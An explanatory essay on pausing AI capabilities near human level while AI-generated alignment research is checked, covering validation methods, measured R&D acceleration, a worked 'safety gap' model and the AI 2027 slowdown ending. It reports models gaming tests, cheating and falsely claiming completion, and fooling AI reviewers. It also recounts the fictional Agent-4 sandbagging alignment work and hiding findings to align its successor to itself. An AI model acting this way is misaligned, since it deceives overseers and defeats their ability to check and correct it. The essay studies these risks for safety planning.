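# Holding AI capabilities at a plateau while AI-generated alignment work is checked

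## What would be held level, and what checking alignment work involves

A capability plateau, or hold, is a period in which no developer makes an AI system more capable than a set level, while people keep using existing systems. Several AI safety proposals would set that level near the ability of a skilled human researcher. Systems at this level would do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and finding out whether they do. People would check the results, and developers would raise capabilities again only once the results had held up.

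The proposals respond to AI systems doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Some of those companies also want to automate alignment research. The safeguards on a future system could then depend on findings that no person worked out and few people have had time to examine.

### How AI systems become more capable

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pretraining, the first stage of making a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Capability has tended to rise with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the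 number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this rule, doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text takes four times the compute.

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods, such as a better network design or cleaner data, that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Researchers often multiply the computing power used by the efficiency of the methods and call the product effective compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer with the same chips would have eight times the effective compute after three years.

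After pretraining, developers train the model further. They show it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, which lets the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to success. Further training of this kind produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and traced this to reasoning models.

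Reasoning models also perform better with more compute at run time, after training is over. A trained model can work longer on a question, attempt it many times and keep the best attempt, or divide a task among copies of itself. It can then complete harder tasks without any change to its parameters.

A plateau would stop any pretraining run that would produce a model above the set capability level, and any further training that would push an existing model past it. It could hardly forbid all training, because much alignment research consists of training models in new ways and studying the results. The limit therefore has to apply to the capability of each newly trained model, which someone has to measure. How to limit run-time compute is less clear. Much of the point of a plateau is to run many copies of a permitted system, perhaps ten thousand, so that they produce a large volume of alignment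 research. But letting one copy think a hundred times longer, or organising many copies into an effective team, might exceed the capability limit without any further training. Algorithmic progress is harder still to halt, because researchers can keep finding better methods in small experiments even if no large training run uses them.

Developers' restrictions on themselves in 2026 were much narrower than this. On August 7, after preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that the company analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Other models received 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic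 delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Neither step capped the capabilities of all the company's systems, and OpenAI's figures show how readily computing power shifts to work that is still allowed.

### What alignment research produces, and how people can check it

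Alignment research produces training methods, tests for bad behaviour, techniques for interpreting a model's internal workings, and arguments about how stronger systems will behave. It is called automated alignment research when AI systems do most or all of the work.

Suppose an AI system working as a researcher reports a training method that removes deception. Before the training, a model misled its users in 12 of every 100 test situations, and afterwards in none. The developer wants to know whether the count is right, and also whether the model has stopped deceiving people, still deceives them in ways the test does not pick up, or has learned to recognise the test and behaves well only there. OpenAI allowed for the last possibility in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which says that some assumptions could break down in future, including the assumption that models cannot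 detect and undermine supervision during training. Checking, or validation, means establishing that a finding is true and that it holds where developers will use it. Checking the deception finding could involve review, replication, prediction or later use.

In a review, someone other than the author goes through the code, data and reasoning. A reviewer might discover that some test situations had ended up in the training examples, or that the scoring program counted evasive answers as honest. Review needs no new experiment, so it is usually the check that takes the least work. It depends on what the author recorded and what the reviewer can follow, and AI systems can write up findings much faster than people can read them.

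Replication in the narrow sense means rerunning the same code on the same data. AI systems already do this well. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates went from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A successful rerun confirms that the reported code gives the reported numbers, but if the deception test is faulty, the rerun will return the same zero. A fuller replication would rebuild the method from its description, apply it to different models and use newly written test situations. This requires training runs. It would expose a method that works on only one model or one set of questions, though a model that recognises tests might still pass.

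Prediction addresses that problem more directly. The checkers identify something that should happen if the finding is true but not if it is false, then test whether it happens. For instance, they could train a model to deceive users whenever a certain phrase appears, then give it to the team applying the new method without revealing the phrase. Afterwards, the phrase should have no effect if the method removes deception, but should still trigger it if the method only improves conduct on familiar tests. OpenAI planned a related exercise in 2023, in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that their techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Checkers know the right answer in such tests because they planted the problem themselves. However, planted deception may not resemble deception that arises unprompted in training, so a method could work on one and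 fail on the other.

Later use means that developers apply the method to a model that does real work and monitor the results. Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) illustrates the scale. One system screens actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent reach a human reviewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Real work puts a model into situations that no tester thought of. But a failure counts as evidence only if somebody notices it, and monitoring is likely to miss successful deception. Later use also requires the developer to depend on the method before the check is complete.

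None of the four checks can involve testing the method on a system above the set level, because nobody has such a system during a plateau. Any claim that the method will work on stronger models therefore has to rest on argument and on trends among existing models.

### The 2023 plan for a human-level alignment researcher

OpenAI turned the idea of using human-level AI systems as alignment researchers into a company programme in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. The announcement started from a weakness in the methods then in use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. That works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI expected that they would not be able to do this for systems much smarter than they are.

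OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first and then use vast amounts of compute to "iteratively align superintelligence". Roughly human-level means able to do research about as well as a skilled human, although OpenAI's announcement gives no test for this. That level is attractive because people could still judge the automated researcher's work, and a developer could run many copies of the researcher. The first researcher would help align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next.

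To align the first one, the team set itself three tasks. It would develop a scalable training method, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. It would validate the resulting model by automating the search for problematic behaviour and problematic internal workings. And it would stress-test the whole process with the deliberately misaligned models described above. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, and aimed to solve the core technical problems in that time, by mid-2027. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

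The plan treated human level as the starting point for scaling and included no halt. It did not require outsiders to check one round of findings before the next increase in capability. It did require a solution to come with evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. If the team fell short of very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately". Proposals for a plateau keep the human-level researcher and make that standard of proof a condition for increasing capabilities further.

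### How near that level AI systems are in late 2026

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's agents now work 3.1 days for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it notes could also be an alignment researcher, by March 2028.

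Anthropic publishes a different measure, which rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product did the grading. The index measures who does the work but not how much faster the work goes.

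Until recently the evidence on speed pointed to less than a doubling. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That no longer settles the matter. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Since October 2025, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

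METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the 80 percent estimate is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would by itself make the pace roughly 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's figures are close enough to this threshold that people can disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a comment the blogger thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating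 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. In it, METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully review the reasoning. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, said it was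 hard to say exactly how much, and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Such self-reports may well be too high, but even an accurate figure would be compatible with the work as a whole going only about twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s and doesn't change the rest, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If half the work goes 12 times as fast, the overall speedup is about 1.85. The other half then limits the overall pace, and in alignment research that half could easily include checking.

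By their developers' own accounts, current systems fall short of a skilled researcher who chooses problems and judges results. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training on its own, though it saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. These measurements cover AI research in general, so studies of AI-generated alignment work are a better guide to whether the systems could do the work needed during a plateau. METR's result also matters for the design of a hold, because a rule that capped only the growth of training compute would not limit what seems to be driving the present acceleration.

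### Four positions

One group would let capabilities rise but forbid developers to base decisions on unchecked alignment findings. Another would hold capabilities near human level until the checking is done, though its members draw the line in different places. The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040 draws it at systems that match or beat top human experts and are cheaper and faster. Others want development to stop sooner, before AI systems can do research at that level. A fourth group would continue in small steps, expecting to learn by aligning each slightly stronger system in turn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes near this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down.

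## Why limiting only the use of unchecked findings can widen the gap

A reliance limit is a rule against basing decisions on alignment findings until somebody has checked them. Of the four positions, it would change developers' work the least, because companies could keep building stronger models.

The safety gap is the difference between the alignment knowledge that current systems require and the sound knowledge actually in use. Checking findings narrows the gap by adding to the sound knowledge in use. A rule that limits only the use of unchecked findings still lets developers build stronger systems, which require more alignment knowledge, so the gap can grow even if everyone obeys the rule.

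### The case for a reliance limit alone

A company can adopt a reliance limit on its own. Its models keep improving at the usual pace, so it keeps its position relative to rivals and has no agreement to enforce. A pause by one lab would mainly change which lab is ahead. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

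The rule also puts little burden on the company. The company pays for reviewers and computing power for replications, and it waits longer before adopting new safety methods. A product is delayed only if its release depends on an unchecked finding.

In return, false findings stay out of decisions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this matters even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. At some point a developer has to combine its evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to covertly pursue its own aims. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that human reviewers miss. Copies of one AI system also share parameters and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

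Suppose ten papers each report evidence that the next system is safe, and each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rest on one theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do, and that theory has a 30 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong rises to 30 percent. A reliance limit would keep the ten papers out of the assessment until someone had examined the theory.

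Alignment papers rarely get such scrutiny today. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes something close to a reliance limit, a code of eight principles for how researchers document, check and rely on safety claims. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie alone reviewed ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 27.8 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, but even then most papers would lack one. Navaie also expects a company that adopts the code before others do to be at a disadvantage, although the disadvantage should be much smaller than that of a pause.

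### How the limit slows one side only

The objection starts from the fact that capability findings are usually quick to check. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train a model in half the time. The team can measure the saving on the first run, use existing tests to see whether the model is as good as before, and start using the method the same week. A model that writes better code gets a higher score, and customers start paying for it soon after release. Bowkis and colleagues call this a tight feedback loop: developers train a model, measure it, adjust the training and start again. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calling AI research and development "pretty verifiable" and well suited to step-by-step improvement on metrics. Even a rule against using unchecked capability findings would therefore cause little delay.

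Alignment researchers cannot directly measure whether a model will act against its developers' intentions when it has the chance to do serious harm, because nobody can safely give it that chance just to find out. They use proxies, such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and readings of a model's internal activity. Then they have to judge what the proxies imply about the real case.

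Part of the difficulty is logical. As Navaie points out, capability research shows that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure. One success shows that a model can prove a theorem, but a thousand tests without deception do not show that it never deceives. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3 percent for a thousand tests. At that rate, a system making a billion decisions would fail three million times. Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble the situations that the model meets in use.

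An alignment result can therefore look right and fail only in conditions nobody has tried. Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the measured performance gap, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

A new model can also invalidate a finding that was sound when researchers made it. Misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions while reasoning. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, whereas earlier models managed only basic word problems this way. Greenblatt cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. He adds that the AI Security Institute found Astra much harder to monitor. Checkers who had confirmed a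 monitoring method on earlier models would have to check it again.

In most sciences, later work corrects the errors that reviewers miss. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an ether, and the idea was abandoned only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues do not think alignment researchers can rely on such corrections, because a mistake might be exposed only by the release of a misaligned system.

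Under a reliance limit, capability findings go straight into the next model, while alignment findings can be used only as fast as checkers can review them. AI assistance may widen this gap. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, MichaelDickens (2026) expects AI systems to be disproportionately good at improving capabilities because they do best on tasks that are easy to measure. He notes that recent models have improved more in mathematics and coding than in writing or philosophy.

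The limit does not cause this difference between the two kinds of research. Without the limit, a developer would use alignment findings, including false ones, as quickly as capability findings. The limit lets the developer avoid those errors, but it delays the use of alignment findings while the developer's models keep getting stronger.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer needs 6 more sound alignment findings for its current systems than it has in use, so the gap starts at 6. Scaling, or building more capable models, raises the number needed by 3 each month. AI systems produce 6 findings a month. Half are sound, but nobody can tell which without checking. Checkers settle 2 findings a month, on average confirming one and refuting the other.

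After 12 months of scaling, the developer needs 6 + 12 × 3 = 42 sound findings beyond those it had at the start. AI systems have produced 72 findings, of which 36 are sound. Checkers have settled 24 of the 72, confirming 12 and refuting 12.

If the developer relies on everything that nobody has refuted, it has 60 findings in use. Only 36 are sound, so the true gap is still 6. The other 24 are false, but the developer counts all 60 and believes it has 18 to spare. If it relies only on confirmed findings, it has 12 in use and knows it has a gap of 30. If it also holds capabilities level, the requirement stays at 6 and one confirmed finding arrives each month, so the gap closes in month 6.

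Using everything leaves a much smaller true gap than a reliance limit, 6 against 30, if the developer does nothing with its imagined surplus. Suppose instead that it scales as fast as its stock of findings seems to allow. The stock grows by 5 a month (6 new findings less 1 refuted), so the developer lets the requirement grow by 5 a month as well. After a year the requirement is 66. The developer believes that the gap is still 6, and nobody knows that it is actually 30, as large as under the reliance limit.

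| Policy | Sound findings in use | False findings in use | True gap | Gap as the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, use everything not refuted (month 12) | 36 | 24 | 6 | None, with 18 to spare |
| Scale as fast as those findings seem to allow (month 12) | 36 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Scale, use only confirmed findings (month 12) | 12 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Hold capabilities, use only confirmed findings (month 6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

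The table treats a false finding as merely useless. One that led a developer to remove a working safeguard would do harm as well.

For the general case, let G₀ be the starting gap, d the number of extra sound findings that scaling calls for each month, c the number of findings that checkers settle each month, and q the share of those that prove sound. Under a reliance limit, the gap after t months is

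G(t) = G₀ + (d − qc)t

as long as AI systems produce findings at least as fast as the checkers settle them. The gap widens whenever qc < d, in other words whenever checkers confirm sound findings more slowly than scaling creates a need for them. A hold sets d to zero, and the gap then closes after G₀/(qc) months.

In the example, qc is 1 and d is 3, so the gap grows by 2 a month. To keep it at 6 while scaling continues, checkers would have to confirm 3 findings a month, which means settling 6, three times as many as they do now. The AI systems produce only 6 findings a month, so shrinking the gap would take more research as well as more checking. If the AI systems doubled their output to 12 findings a month without any increase in checking, the gap would still be 30 after a year, and more findings would be waiting to be checked.

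Waiting to stop scaling lengthens the hold, which weakens one possible argument for the limit, that the developer can see the gap widening and stop when it gets too large. Each month of scaling adds 2 to the gap, which takes the checkers 2 more months to clear. A developer that began its hold after a year would need 30 months to close the gap, compared with 6 if it had begun immediately.

### Which assumptions drive the result

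The example assumes that scaling continues however large the gap becomes, and the objection depends on this assumption more than on any of the numbers. A reliance limit keeps unchecked findings from supporting decisions, so its effect depends on which decisions need support. Suppose a company may train a stronger model only if it has checked evidence that the model will be safe. A shortage of such evidence then blocks the next training run. In the example, the gap starts at 6, so this rule would act as a hold and the developer would have to stop on the first day.

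The objection applies if the company scales by default and uses alignment findings only to choose its safeguards, because a reliance limit then removes some of its evidence without slowing it down. Supporters of the limit can avoid the objection by extending it to decisions about training, but the limit would then have about the same drawbacks as a hold, including the chance it gives rivals to gain ground.

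The checkers in the example pick findings at random. If they could recognise sound findings in advance and examined only those, they would confirm 2 a month, and the gap would still reach 18 after a year. The result would be the same if all the AI research were sound, because the checkers could still settle only 2 findings a month. Good selection would help more if a few findings mattered far more than the rest, but the example counts them all equally.

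The share of sound findings is a guess. Bowkis and colleagues cite two error rates from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Ordinary research tasks can be completed, so these rates cannot be used to set q, but they suggest that false results become common as the work approaches the limit of what a model can do.

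The example also assumes that the checkers have perfect judgement. If they passed one false finding in five, two or three would come into use over the year, and the developer would estimate the gap at 27 or 28 when it was really 30. If all the checkers shared a blind spot, they could pass many related false findings, and the developer's estimate would be much further off.

Instead of a hold, the developer could slow scaling so that it called for 1 new finding a month rather than 3. The checkers would then keep up, and the gap would stay at 6. A hold that left checking capacity unchanged would bring only brief relief, since the gap would return to 6 three months after scaling resumed at the old pace. The advantage of a hold is that it can close the gap even when checking is slow, which gives the developer time to speed up checking.

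### Evidence for and against the asymmetry

One of Anthropic's tests shows how quickly AI improves at work that is easy to score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that the result does not mean real training runs go 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is still informative because they all had the same task.

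A timer and a fixed set of checks decide the score, so nobody has to interpret it. Anthropic needed a more elaborate test to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared their proposals with the human's choice. It rated the proposal from Anthropic's best model better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other cases where the human had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20 percent of the time. These percentages can't be compared with the 52-fold speed-up to tell which ability is improving faster. Judgement is much harder to score, since this test needed sessions with known outcomes and an AI judge that the company was willing to trust.

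Capability scores can mislead too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4 percent had serious faults. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. These faulty tests lowered scores. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined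 could reproduce some of the solutions or problem texts from memory, and these leaked answers raised scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

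So developers get a capability score within days, but people may take more than a year to learn how far to trust it. This weakens the premise but does not reverse it. A faulty coding benchmark does little to slow capabilities growth, because developers keep training stronger models and customers notice when a model cannot do the work. But a faulty alignment benchmark could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, and there may be no customer able to notice.

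Capability and alignment research also each include some work with quick feedback and some with slow feedback. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they watch a metric. In normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue, and people have a poor record of settling such disputes. Capability research needs interpretation and judgement as well as metrics, and much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff* cites a similar division by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who expects red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a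 model misbehave) and evaluations to be easier to automate than threat modelling.

Some alignment work is already about as quick to score as a coding task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and automatic benchmarks then scored it. For every failure, the model trained with the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they had public benchmarks, and they treat the scores as proxies.

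Quick scoring can make the gap in the worked example much smaller. Suppose benchmarks could settle 3 of the 6 monthly findings at once, leaving the checkers to settle 2 of the other 3. Together they would confirm 2.5 sound findings a month, and the gap after a year would be 12 instead of 30. If benchmarks could settle 4 of the 6, the gap would stay at 6. This assumes that easily scored findings can replace the others, which they often cannot. For example, a lower rate of compliance with harmful requests does not show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

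Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also slow capability research, which gives companies commercial reasons to solve them. But he notes that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that solutions from the wider sciences may come too late if AI systems are by then rapidly improving their successors. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt, who worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found that on hard-to-check tasks the apparent quality of AI output was improving faster than its actual quality. He thought this probably hurt safety work only modestly more than capability work for the time being, but he expected the difference to grow as companies fixed the problems that mattered most to their customers.

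Stronger models may also speed up checking, which is one reason some people give for continuing to scale. AI agents helped OpenAI audit SWE-bench Pro, and the company says flaws in benchmarks are easier to find than they were even a short time ago. But of the 286 tasks that a first filter flagged, the agent-led review judged only 200 broken, while human reviewers judged 249 broken. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Greenblatt found AI reviewers useful in straightforward cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that another AI had done work it had not done. They were also much more likely to miss cheating when they weren't told what kind to look for.

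If AI help doubled the checkers' rate every four months, the rate would triple in a little over six months. Even without a hold, the gap in the example would peak at between 13 and 14 and then begin to shrink. But Amdahl's law applies to checking as well. If AI could speed up only half the work of a check, such as rerunning code and searching for bugs, even instant help would at most double the checkers' rate. They would then settle 4 findings a month, and the gap would be 18 after a year of scaling.

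## One developer stops and spends its lead on checking

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can stop raising capabilities without anyone's agreement. Its lead is the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. During that time, it can keep its systems near human level, check their alignment work and still be first when it resumes. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead, as distinct from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows or stops even though others will overtake it.

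A developer might drop out of the race because it thinks the risk of going on is too high, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on others. It could still publish safety research for everyone to use, but the companies that stayed in the race would still pose the risk it wanted to avoid. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If only the first country stops, the risk rises by 10 percentage points. Spending a lead on checking avoids this increase, because the leader resumes before its rival catches up.

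The hold can last only as long as the lead, though, and if every developer races to build a lead to use later for safety, nobody may have much of one. Even a cautious plan can begin with a race, as in Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which advises an imaginary responsible developer, Magma, to scale aggressively until AI makes its software research about three times as fast. Until then, Magma would put most of its safety resources into preparation, including warning others about the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and building extreme security.

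### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The most detailed account of a developer using up its lead is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research. In October 2027, when the Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind, the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

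By then OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which can make its AI research go 70 times as fast as it would without AI. In tests run by Agent-3, an older model, copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 normally used part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover during tasks that give no reason for them. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders hesitate, because each anomaly could have an innocent explanation and a pause might give DeepCent the lead.

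OpenBrain does not stop while only the company knows about the evidence in its safety team's memo. Then a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company, and the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory that half a million copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages and pick out lies, which the alignment team uses to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. All the versions claim the methods are too complicated for people to understand,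 but they contradict one another under further questioning.

The researchers then check Agent-4's earlier statements with the lie detector. They find that it had mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network is doing from its internal workings. Agent-4 had hidden the solution so that it could align the next system to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3 and other older models.

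All this happens in October, when the developer also trains a replacement, Safer-1. It has to reason in English, and its training does not reward reasoning that merely looks good, since that could teach it to hide its real thoughts. The change greatly reduces its capability, and Safer-1 makes research only 20 times as fast. It is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same as Agent-4's, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting.

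Hundreds of alignment researchers then use Safer-1 as a test bed. They try many training methods and read each resulting model's reasoning to see which goals and principles from OpenBrain's written specification it has learned. AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. People read and argue about the experiment reports and the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). By January 2028 the researchers have Safer-2, which is more capable than Safer-1 and which the story describes as aligned and transparent.

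In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up with OpenBrain by December. The two governments discuss a mutual slowdown but reach no agreement.

Scaling has resumed by January, and capabilities soon pass their old peak. Safer-3 arrives in February, makes research 200 times as fast and beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. People can no longer follow its reasoning, so they rely on Safer-2 to read it. Safer-4 arrives in April and is vastly smarter than the best humans in every domain. AI systems have written most of its safety case and most of its tests. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain continues. OpenBrain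 releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public in May.

The slowdown is therefore a short hold followed by fast scaling. OpenBrain's best system is weaker than Agent-4 for about four months, and superintelligence follows about two months later. Even during the hold, the AI is above human level, since it speeds up the company's research 20-fold, far more than anything METR measured at Anthropic in 2026. If that speedup applied equally to alignment research, three months with Safer-1 would produce five years' worth of findings, and people would have three months to check them. Two months at Safer-3's speed would produce 33 years' worth. People check most closely in the autumn and can hardly check at all in April, when it is too late to correct a mistake.

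The plan also depends on a capable model that reasons in readable English, which OpenBrain trains within a month. GPT-6 Astra can apparently solve hard mathematics problems without written reasoning, which suggests that real developers might have to give up a good deal of capability to get a model that reasons in readable English.

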